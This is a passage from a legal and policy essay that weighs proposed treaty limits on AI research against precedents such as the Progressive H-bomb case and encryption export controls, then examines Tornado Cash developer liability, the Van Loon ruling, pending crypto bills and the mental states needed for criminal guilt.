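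A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it, and they would have to stop "prohibited" research. Under the draft, they also could not assist or share prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the ban by dividing a project between countries, for example if a company in one country hired an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

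Much of the open work on decentralised training could fall under Article VIII. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in public, and a researcher who wanted to publish an improved version of its method would first have to find out whether the division considered it a route to superintelligence. Hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model without exchanging patients' records are a harder case, because they may need some of the same techniques. The exemption for medical research would probably protect their model but might not protect a paper that explained the techniques in general terms.

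Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers near the boundary and impose penalties proportionate and severe enough to deter them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest that governments might consider extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The agency would also give people a secure way to report dangerous discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues mention a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work.

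They expect most researchers to comply because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. That seems right about the staff of universities and large companies, who depend on salaries, conferences and grants. The argument is less reassuring about volunteers who think the ban is unjust, and they would be the most likely to carry out a banned run.

### Why limit research as well as chips

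Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They defend it mainly by arguing that a limit on computation that keeps dangerous models out of reach today would become nearly useless if training kept getting more efficient. By an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week.

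Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They would rather restrict a fairly small number of researchers than watch everyone who owns a computer. They worry more about sudden discoveries, which might come without warning, than about steady progress. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

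This is a serious argument, and anyone who supports a limit on training but opposes all limits on research has to explain how the training limit would last without them. But the argument supports some parts of Article VIII much better than others. Despite the hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI, the article also restricts chip design and manufacture, and improvements in chipmaking serve phones, cars and hospital scanners too.

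The plan also depends on there being few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them matter most, although tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI. These estimates assume that only people have research skill. In 2026, unreleased AI models helped researchers find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and a person with such a model may need much less expertise of their own.

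### Nuclear secrets and The Progressive

Scher and colleagues support each article with precedents, though they say that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Their main precedent for Article VIII is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this Act, information about making nuclear weapons or the material for them is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas most secrets become secret only when an official classifies them.

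The government tested this rule against the press in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, the editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical passages. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted material, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

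His order was a prior restraint, like the licensing rules that Bernstein challenged. Besides posing the dangers that Fletcher described, such orders keep the public from reading the work and judging whether the secret was worth keeping, as it could if the government prosecuted the author after publication. A jury could also acquit that author, but one who disobeys an order can normally be punished for contempt even if the order turns out to be unconstitutional.

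The Supreme Court had left open the possibility that the government could block publication in rare cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it struck down an order against a scandal sheet but said the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it voted six to three against stopping newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices in the majority would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

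In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (1979) described the case as a clash between alleged vital security interests and the doctrine against prior restraint. According to Lexplug's summary of the case, Judge Warren distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical and no specific statute forbade printing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly forbade disclosing restricted data. On 26 March he issued a longer-lasting injunction.

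Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since a large enough catastrophe can justify censorship at almost any probability. A judge who uses it needs some independent evidence that the particular publication would make the catastrophe more likely.

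That evidence was weak in Morland's case. The defence's experts said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. In their affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents and ordinary physics. Warren himself did not think anyone could build a bomb in a basement with the article's help, though he thought it might speed up a medium-sized country's programme.

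The injunction also failed. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* explains that other newspapers published the information in the meantime. The government gave up, and the article appeared in November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it binds nobody, and whether the born-secret rule is constitutional remains unsettled. The case shows that a frightened judge may ban a publication for a while, but it gives very little support to the idea that he can keep a secret that outsiders can rediscover.

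Secrecy is probably only part of the reason few countries have built nuclear weapons. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is expensive to make and fairly easy for inspectors to track. AI chips play the same role in the draft MIRI agreement. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability can fall to a third every year as researchers find more efficient methods. This makes controlling knowledge more important for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, and a single leak more damaging.

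### Secret patents and exports without a border

A longer-lasting precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which US agencies can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret and even forbid her to use it. Agencies have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But the government learns of these inventions through patent applications, and an open-source project that gives its code away has no reason to file one.

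An American who shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export". An engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence, because the law treats her as if she had sent it to his country. This is a useful precedent for restricting private teaching, but US export rules generally exempt technology that is already published and research meant for open publication. The same engineer could often publish her explanation in a journal without a licence, which Article VIII would ban.

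### Were the encryption controls a success?

Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules under which officials investigated Zimmermann, and write that the government used them until 1996 to prevent private companies from developing and using cryptography more widely. Their account makes the policy sound more successful than it was. The rules never forbade Americans to develop or use encryption at home, and officials did not relax them until 2000. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says instead that the government's attempt to control advanced encryption ultimately failed.

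Both descriptions are partly true, because the government had two aims. It failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States, as the rapid spread of PGP showed, but it did slow the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, because companies that wanted foreign customers had to sell them weaker versions. Netscape's international web browser used keys so short that a French researcher broke one in about eight days in 1995. Some of the damage outlasted the policy, since researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

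The controls delayed the widespread use of strong encryption by several years and made many innocent people less safe. Whether that counts as success depends on what a government needs. An intelligence agency that wants to read foreign messages benefits from every year in which most people use weak encryption. Scher and colleagues need much more than delay, because they write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard, a control that leaked within days failed, and they would have done better to present it as a warning.

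Supporters of a ban could reply that a large model is harder to make than PGP. Zimmermann wrote PGP alone at home, while even a very efficient training run currently needs many expensive chips. The American rules also failed because foreigners in the 1990s were free to write and publish encryption, which a worldwide treaty would prevent in the case of training. These are good reasons to expect a ban on training to work better than the encryption controls did. They apply less well to a ban on publishing methods, because a paper on training is as easy to copy as PGP was.

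### Export law and AI models

American officials have already tried to use export control on AI, with mixed results. In the last week of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country, and that officials would have refused applications by default. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained with American chip technology.

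The rule exempted published weights, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes how the limit for unpublished weights rose with the computation used to train the best published model. If a company released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival's secret model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, since foreigners could already download a model that had taken more computation.

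The exemption for published weights made sense in a rule meant to stop rivals from obtaining American secrets, but it is backwards for anyone who fears the technology itself. A company could have committed a crime by privately sending its weights to one foreign customer, but not by releasing the same weights to the whole world. The draft MIRI agreement treats publication as one of the main dangers.

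BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January, but according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters did not have to comply with most of it for 120 days. In May, shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. No court considered whether the rule was constitutional.

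Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a harsher bill the same January. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China and stopped Americans from doing AI research there or with many Chinese institutions. People who wilfully broke the ban could have gone to prison for up to 20 years. The bill had no general exemption for open weights, and anyone in China can download a file from a public website, so prosecutors might have used it against an American who posted a model online. This would have revived the argument about whether posting PGP was an export. Congress did not pass the bill.

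On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to force Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Earlier in June, a presidential order on testing new models had stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October 2026 that the result was nonetheless a licensing system in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

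The Anthropic case shows that officials can remove a model within days if one company runs it on its own computers. They could not have done this with open weights already on thousands of other people's machines. The rule, the bill and the action against Anthropic all concerned what happens to a model or its technology once it exists, and none of them made it a crime to train a model above a certain size.

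### The dispute over AI and cryptography

The question of whether to publish dangerous methods returned to cryptography in late 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately discovered weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

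VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and that some officials feared China would steal it. On 7 December, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Its anonymous sources said the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, was also considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

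OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Others thought such control was pointless. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quoted the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes the most careful version of this objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should be cautious about how they disclose a weakness, especially if people need time to fix it, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so a ban on trying would leave everyone relying on systems that nobody had properly tested. She also doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded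 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but other cryptographers have held similar views for decades.

Her distinction works well for encryption because vulnerable encryption can be replaced. The companies can keep a weakness secret while everyone moves to the newer standards, and after that the secret will matter much less. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move by the middle of 2027. Scher and colleagues do not think a similar fix exists for superintelligence. A more efficient training method would stay dangerous until someone knew how to make superintelligence safe, so governments would have to keep it secret for decades instead of months.

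The two sides disagree less about borders than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they want a treaty with China before anything else. Goldwasser's objection is therefore stronger against the NSA's plan, which would restrict only companies the US government can reach, than against a worldwide agreement, though it still applies if some countries refuse to join.

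### What an American court would ask

If the United States signed such a treaty, Congress would have to pass laws to carry it out, and those laws would have to respect the First Amendment because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. No court has considered a ban of this kind on AI research, so what follows is inference from cases about other subjects.

A judge would probably begin by separating the limits on training in Article IV from the limits on research in Article VIII. Running a calculation on thousands of chips communicates nothing, and the government could treat it as conduct, much as it treated running a mixer. A developer might object that he trains models to express himself, but a limit measured in FLOP is the same for every idea. The free-speech objection is therefore weak against Article IV, though it is strong against Article VIII.

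The legality of the bans on publishing and teaching would depend largely on the material's form. Under *Corley*, the government might be able to restrict a working training program because of what it does. A research paper in plain English only conveys ideas, so a law against publishing it would have to pass the stricter test for laws aimed at ideas.

Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, as that test requires. Lawyers would argue over whether suppressing a particular paper would help prevent it. Most papers make training slightly more efficient, and Scher and colleagues worry about their combined effect, which fits poorly with a test based on direct and immediate harm. The government would also have to explain why the ban would work when related methods were already public, which was the weak point in its case against The Progressive.

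The best precedent for the government is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 terrorism case that the draft does not cite. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to punish people for training banned foreign groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court deferred to the government's judgment about the danger and did not require proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack. But the law banned only help given to a listed group or coordinated with one. By analogy, Congress could more easily punish an expert who coached a group through a banned training run than a professor who put her lectures online for everyone.

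A court would also ask whether the law punished people after they published or made them get permission first. If researchers had to submit papers for review, the law would need the safeguards that Judge Fletcher described in Bernstein's case, and the draft doesn't provide them. Researchers could ask where the boundary lies, but the head of the technical body could immediately move it for up to thirty days if he saw a security risk. Nothing in Article VIII lets a researcher appeal to a judge. Congress could add these protections to the American law, though they would slow the response to a sudden discovery.

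Punishing authors after publication would avoid the rule against prior restraint, but a criminal law has to be clear in advance about what it forbids. Article VIII refers to methods that would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. Researchers often cannot tell how large an improvement is until others have tried it at scale, so an author could break the law with no way of knowing it.

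Congress has written a narrower law about bombs. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A similar law on AI would cover someone who taught a method to people he knew were preparing a banned run. It would not achieve what Scher and colleagues want, because it would leave most textbooks, lectures and open-source projects alone, and these can spread a dangerous method just as effectively when the author means no harm.

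## Does liability end when the developer gives up control?

After 2020, Tornado Cash's developers could not have kept a thief out of its pools. People who regard code as speech think an author's responsibility ends once the author loses control, if not earlier. The prosecutors in Storm's case thought his responsibility lasted as long as he kept other parts of the service running, while the Dutch judges counted the decision to give up control against Pertsev. Supporters of research limits would rather stop developers before they lose control, because nobody can recall a method once it is public.

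Developers have won one important ruling on software that nobody controls, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It concerned the sanctions on Tornado Cash. It did not decide whether the developers were criminals, though people often cite it as if it did.

### What the Treasury tried to block

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over the sanctions it imposed on the mixer in August 2022. One, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort without attracting Russian hackers' attention. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address. The original sanctions covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later, the Treasury issued a new list of 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised under its token holders' voting system.

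The Treasury relied mainly on IEEPA, the law behind one of the charges against Storm. To sanction the pools under that law, the Treasury had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or group, that the pools were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them. A trial judge in Texas agreed with the Treasury on every point. He also rejected the users' free-speech claim, which they did not pursue on appeal.

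On 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously reversed his decision. Willett, who wrote the opinion, decided the case on just one of the three points, holding that the immutable pools were not property.

### Why the pools were not property

Congress did not define "property" when it passed IEEPA in 1977. Courts often accepted an agency's reasonable definition of an unclear word until June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Willett consulted dictionaries from the period and concluded that property is something a person can own. An owner needs at least some power over a thing, and one of the most basic rights of ownership is to keep other people from using it. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers targeted by the sanctions could still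 withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury's regulations count "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature" as property. Willett answered that everything else on the regulations' list, from bank deposits to ships, is something a person can own, so contracts and services must be ownable too. He then held that the pools were neither contracts nor services.

A contract needs at least two parties. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can restock it or unplug it, but nobody can unplug the pools. He added that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it by making the contracts immutable. That last point is the least convincing step in the opinion, because an owner who gives up the ability to unplug his machine makes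 his offer permanent, which is close to the opposite of revoking it. The outcome didn't depend on it, however, because Willett had already held that nobody could own the pools.

Willett rejected the argument about services because a service involves human effort, and he described the pools as tools that people use in performing one. The person performing the service could be the user, who starts each deposit and withdrawal. But a prosecutor could accept Willett's description and still argue that the founders used the pools to provide a mixing service, which they offered through the website.

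The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. But the creators earn nothing from the pools, and the Treasury had no evidence that any of the token holders who earned fees through the relayer registry were foreign. With better evidence, a court might therefore decide a case about the registry differently.

### What the court left open

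The ruling protects only immutable contracts. Willett noted that the developers could disconnect the changeable ones to comply with sanctions, which suggests that a court might treat those contracts as property. He took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the pools. The law firm BCLP pointed out in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many projects run by token holders keep some control over their networks, so the reasoning does not seem to cover them.

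Willett admitted that his reading left a gap in the government's powers. Congress had written IEEPA before the modern internet existed, and he thought Congress, not judges, should close the gap.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. According to Coin Center (2025), it removed both the protocol and the website from its list. This went further than the ruling required, since the website had never been immutable. Semenov stayed on the list under his own name. In April the trial judge in Texas also barred the Treasury from enforcing the old designation. The Treasury had opposed this, arguing that the case was over. Americans could again send their own ether through the pools without violating the sanctions on the mixer, but dealing with the Lazarus Group remained illegal.

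### Why the ruling does not decide a criminal case

A person who starts a forest fire can be guilty of arson even though nobody owns the fire and he can no longer control it. A developer's guilt likewise depends on what he did and what he knew. That is a different test from whether the government may block a thing, which depends on what the thing is and who has rights in it. Willett had no reason to consider a developer's actions or knowledge, because none of the six users was accused of anything.

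Even Pertsev's supporters accept this distinction. Coin Center, which brought its own lawsuit against the sanctions, wrote in its report for his defence that the legal issues in that suit and in his prosecution were "completely different" and that the outcome of one would not affect the other.

The sanctions charge against Storm looks closer to *Van Loon* because it uses the same statute, but prosecutors did not need to prove that anybody owned the pools. They accused him of conspiring to deal with the Lazarus Group, and the ether that the group put into the pools is something people can own. Judges in New York are also free to disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

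The opinion is more useful to the defence for its account of the facts. Willett wrote that Tornado Cash would be "powerless to stop" the Lazarus Group from using the pools, even if it wanted to. The defence can cite this against any suggestion that Storm should have frozen stolen money, but it does not rebut evidence that he ran the website, which the court did not discuss in detail.

Control over the money is not necessarily part of the crime either. Judge Failla held that section 1960 does not require it, and the Dutch judges said the same about concealment. In both countries, a developer's loss of control is evidence about his conduct and intentions, but it would be a complete defence only if he had done nothing else relevant to the charge.

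### The parts that people could still change

The founders no longer controlled the pools, but the token votes, the relayer registry and the website could still change.

An attack in May 2023 showed how little control votes gave anyone over the pools. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that an attacker passed a malicious proposal that gave them 1.2 million votes, compared with roughly 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker then controlled the whole voting system and could take tokens that other people had locked up to vote. But even someone with every vote could not remove ether from the pools or stop anyone from depositing it. The founders' claim that no vote could have blocked the Lazarus Group is therefore true of the pools.

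The relayer registry gave its managers more influence, since they could change its terms or fees. But a relayer dropped from the official list could still submit withdrawals, and users could withdraw without a relayer. New rules might therefore have made laundering slower or less private, but could not have prevented it.

The website gave its operator more power than the founders' lawyers usually suggest. In early 2024, users found that malicious code in one version of the site had been sending depositors' secrets to an outside server. Whoever controls the site can use those secrets to steal from careless users, although the contracts themselves give him no such power. There is no sign that Storm or his colleagues ever did this. Still, a user who could not check the code had to trust whoever ran the site, much as he would trust a bank clerk.

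The defence asks whether the founders could have stopped thieves from laundering the stolen money. The founders probably couldn't have, since a thief with $600 million can hire someone who knows how to reach a smart contract without a website. The prosecutors focused more on whether the founders could have stopped helping, which they clearly could. A shopkeeper who keeps selling crowbars to a known burglar for his burglaries can be an accomplice even if other shops would have served him.

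This argument works only for the parts that the developers kept running. It barely helps prosecutors convict someone who uploads an immutable contract, hosts no website, holds no tokens and never touches the project again. They would have to rely on what that person did and intended up to the upload.

### A flaw that nobody can repair

Immutability also prevents the developers from helping honest users. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash. It warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by the mixer and similar privacy programs (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

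The advice to withdraw suggests that users' deposits are in danger as well as their privacy. Withdrawing money cannot make an old transaction private again, because the record stays on the public ledger. But if an attacker could forge the proofs that the pools check, he could withdraw ether without having deposited any. Once he had emptied a pool, Alice could not recover her deposit from it, even with a valid proof.

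A bank that found such a hole could suspend withdrawals, repair its system and refund anyone who had lost money. The owner of a changeable contract might be able to pause it or move the deposits somewhere safe. Storm, Pertsev and Semenov can do none of this. They can tell depositors to leave, as the foundation did, but some may never see the warning, and the developers cannot withdraw for them because only the depositors have the secrets.

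Leaving is also risky, because withdrawals become less private as the pool empties. Someone hiding her money from a stalker has to choose between withdrawing early, while many others are too, and waiting for a quieter moment at the risk of losing everything.

A programmer could write a new set of pools with sound cryptography and invite everyone to move. But under the reasoning in Pertsev's case, he would be building a tool for concealing money after years of publicity about how criminals used the last one. The people best able to replace the faulty pools therefore have good reason not to try. If the Dutch appeals court upholds the conviction, it should explain whether a developer can fix a security flaw without accepting his users' crimes.

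### Is giving up control a wrong in itself?

The Dutch judges thought Pertsev could not use his lack of control over the program as an excuse, because he had chosen to give up that control. This reasoning has considerable merit. A driver who cuts his own brake cables can't defend himself by saying he was unable to stop. If inability were always an excuse, anyone planning to help criminals would first make his program immutable.

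But the comparison to cutting brake cables is slightly unfair, because developers, unlike someone who cuts the cables, have honest reasons to give up control of a contract that holds other people's money. Anyone who can rewrite the contract may be able to steal the deposits, and so may a hacker or kidnapper who gets their keys. The founders removed that danger for every user in 2020, but the flaw found in 2026 shows that they exposed users to a different one. A developer could reasonably have judged either danger to be greater.

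The founders gave up control of the pools in May 2020, almost two years before the Ronin theft. Before blaming them for that decision, a court should ask what they could foresee at the time, and whether they made the pools immutable to defeat the police or to reassure depositors. The same act can serve both purposes, so messages from the time are important evidence. Publishing an AI model's weights is also irreversible, but no court has decided whether that would count against the publisher under a ban.

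Developers also face conflicting incentives. After *Van Loon*, the Treasury can more easily sanction a contract that somebody can change than one that nobody can. But Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires organisations run by token holders to use contracts "capable of upgrade or amendment". A team that obeys such a law may expose its contracts to sanctions, but if it throws away its keys to avoid sanctions, a prosecutor may cite that choice against it.

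It seems fairest not to treat giving up control as a crime in itself or as an excuse for other conduct. Developers who give up their keys should not be liable for failing to do what has become impossible, but they should remain liable for what they did before and for any help they continue to give.

Under American conspiracy law, a person who has joined a criminal agreement does not leave it just by becoming inactive. He has to clearly break with it, such as by telling the others that he is out or reporting them to the police. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2013) that the defendant has to prove he withdrew. A founder who gave up control of the pools but kept improving the website would have trouble proving that. If he does withdraw, he is not responsible for what the others do later, and prosecutors normally have five years from then to charge him. A developer who never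 joined a criminal agreement does not need to withdraw to avoid liability for conspiracy.

### Bills to protect developers without control

Many developers want a clearer rule and have asked Congress to make liability depend on control over users' money. The Treasury's 2019 guidance already contained this idea. Suppose a wallet needs two keys to make a payment, one held by the customer and the other by a company. Under the guidance, the company is not a money transmitter if it only adds its approval, because it cannot move the money on its own.

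The Justice Department adopted a version of the idea two weeks after Storm's conviction. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, announced that the department would not approve new charges under branch (C) of section 1960 where the software was truly decentralised and only automated transactions between users, and the accused had no custody and control of users' assets. That description seems to fit the Tornado Cash pools well. But the policy applied only to new charges, so it did not end Storm's case, and another administration could drop the policy.

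Three bills would put some form of the rule into law:

| Bill | Who would qualify | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, Senate version of January 2026 | A developer or provider with no legal right, and no independent ability, to carry out transactions with users' assets without someone else's approval | Treatment as a money transmitter merely for publishing software, helping users hold their own assets or supporting a network |
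| CLARITY Act, passed by the House in July 2025 | Developers who don't control users' assets, and people engaged in certain decentralised finance activities | Money transmission rules for the developers; parts of securities and commodities law for the activities, but not the rules against fraud |
| Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, February 2026 | Anyone who does not control customers' money | Section 1960 itself |

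Tom Emmer, a Minnesota Republican, introduced the first of these ideas in the House in 2018. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version. The *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (CLARITY Act) is a much larger bill whose main purpose is to divide the regulation of digital commodities between two federal agencies. It also provides for certifying a blockchain system as "mature", which depends partly on whether anyone controls the system. That certificate would help determine which agency regulates the asset, but it would not establish whether a founder had committed a crime.

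In *Van Loon*, Willett asked whether anybody could change or disable the software. All three bills apply a different test, which is whether the developer can move users' money on his own. If he can't, he could change the software every day and host the only website and still qualify. Storm would probably have qualified. Under the Senate bill's wording, Rodriguez and Hill might have qualified too, even though their server arranged every mix, because each Samourai user had to approve the joint transaction with his own key.

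That is why Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to the protection for developers in January 2026. They warned that it would weaken section 1960 and leave a gap that could attract drug cartels and other organised criminals. They also complained that their committee had not had a proper chance to review the protection before the Banking Committee took it up.

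Supporters reply that prosecutors could still charge a developer with laundering or breaching sanctions if he meant to help criminals. The bills as written do allow this, and Storm would still face his retrial if any of them passed. But section 1960 is the only charge on which Storm, Rodriguez and Hill have been convicted, so Grassley and Durbin were right that prosecutors would lose a great deal from the change.

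A rule that bases liability on control over money has the advantage that a programmer can easily apply it before publishing anything, without having to guess what a jury might make of his website. But it is too lenient on someone who runs a mixing server for years, knows that thieves are using it and takes a fee from each of them. Congress could protect publishing and maintaining software without protecting the operation of such a server. It would then have to define where maintenance ends and operation begins, which the lawyers in Storm's case argued about for four weeks.

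None of the bills has become law. The Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act in a procedural vote on 15 September 2026, which PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called a major setback for the industry. Congress can still pass the bill, but its supporters will have to start again if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

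## What must a developer know or intend?

Storm's lawyers accepted that he knew criminals were using Tornado Cash. According to Mayer Brown, they compared it to a hammer or an encrypted messaging app and argued that knowing about misuse doesn't make the maker of a neutral tool a criminal. Prosecutors answered that he had carried on for the money.

### From purpose to recklessness

Suppose Daniel hosts the website of a program that hides cryptocurrency payments and has 10,000 users. A woman emails him that a thief moved her stolen coins through the program last week, and she attaches the records. Daniel could add a filter that would stop many thieves. He reads the email but doesn't reply or add the filter, and he keeps the site running. The table ranks five mental elements, roughly from most to least blameworthy.

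| Mental element | What a prosecutor must prove | Does the email prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Daniel wanted the crime to succeed | No, it shows what he learned, not what he wanted |
| Knowledge | He knew of the crime, or was practically certain it would happen | Perhaps for "some thief will use the site again", but not for any particular theft |
| Wilful blindness | He believed a crime was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out | No, because he read the email |
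| Conditional intent | He knowingly accepted a considerable chance of the crime | It depends on how many of his users are thieves |
| Recklessness | He consciously ran a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Possibly, if the filter was cheap and worked well |

American courts generally treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, since otherwise people could escape conviction by choosing not to find out. But the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that wilful blindness requires deliberate action to avoid the truth. Merely failing to investigate is not enough. Daniel would come close to wilful blindness if he began to suspect thefts and set his email program to delete every message containing the word "stolen".

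Conditional intent depends partly on what share of deposits is stolen. The chance that Daniel is helping a thief with any given deposit is tiny if one in 10,000 is stolen, but considerable if the share is nearly 30%, as the Dutch judges found for Tornado Cash. A prosecutor must also prove that Daniel accepted that chance. If he sincerely believed that the thieves had moved to another service, he did not accept it, though a jury might still call him reckless for relying on a hunch.

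Recklessness is usually ranked below conditional intent, but Daniel can answer an allegation of recklessness by arguing that the risk was justified because honest users needed the privacy. Conditional intent does not involve weighing benefits against harms, so it could in principle apply to a developer whom a jury would not consider reckless.

One offence can also require different mental elements for different facts. On the section 1960 charge, for example, an email from a victim could help prove that Storm knew the money came from crime, but it would do little to show that he had agreed with anyone to run the business.

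### Encouraging misuse

Many of the American rules on products with both lawful and unlawful uses come from copyright lawsuits. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, although Sony knew that some buyers would copy films illegally. Most people used the machines to record a programme and watch it later, which was lawful.

The Court faced a harder case in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users copy files directly from each other's computers. No central server handled the files, so the companies could not see who was copying what. A study for the film and music companies that sued them found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads were illegal.

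Grokster and StreamCast had won in the Ninth Circuit, which held that their decentralised software kept them from knowing about specific infringements. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Justice David Souter wrote that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that results.

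Plenty of evidence showed that aim. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that was losing in court. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would put the company in the news. When users emailed to ask how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded, both companies helped them.

Neither company had built a filter, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. Souter treated these facts as supporting evidence. He wrote that a missing filter alone could not establish liability if the product had substantial lawful uses, and that technical support and product updates alone were not enough either. The Dutch judges gave much more weight to Pertsev's updates when they found that he had accepted the thefts.

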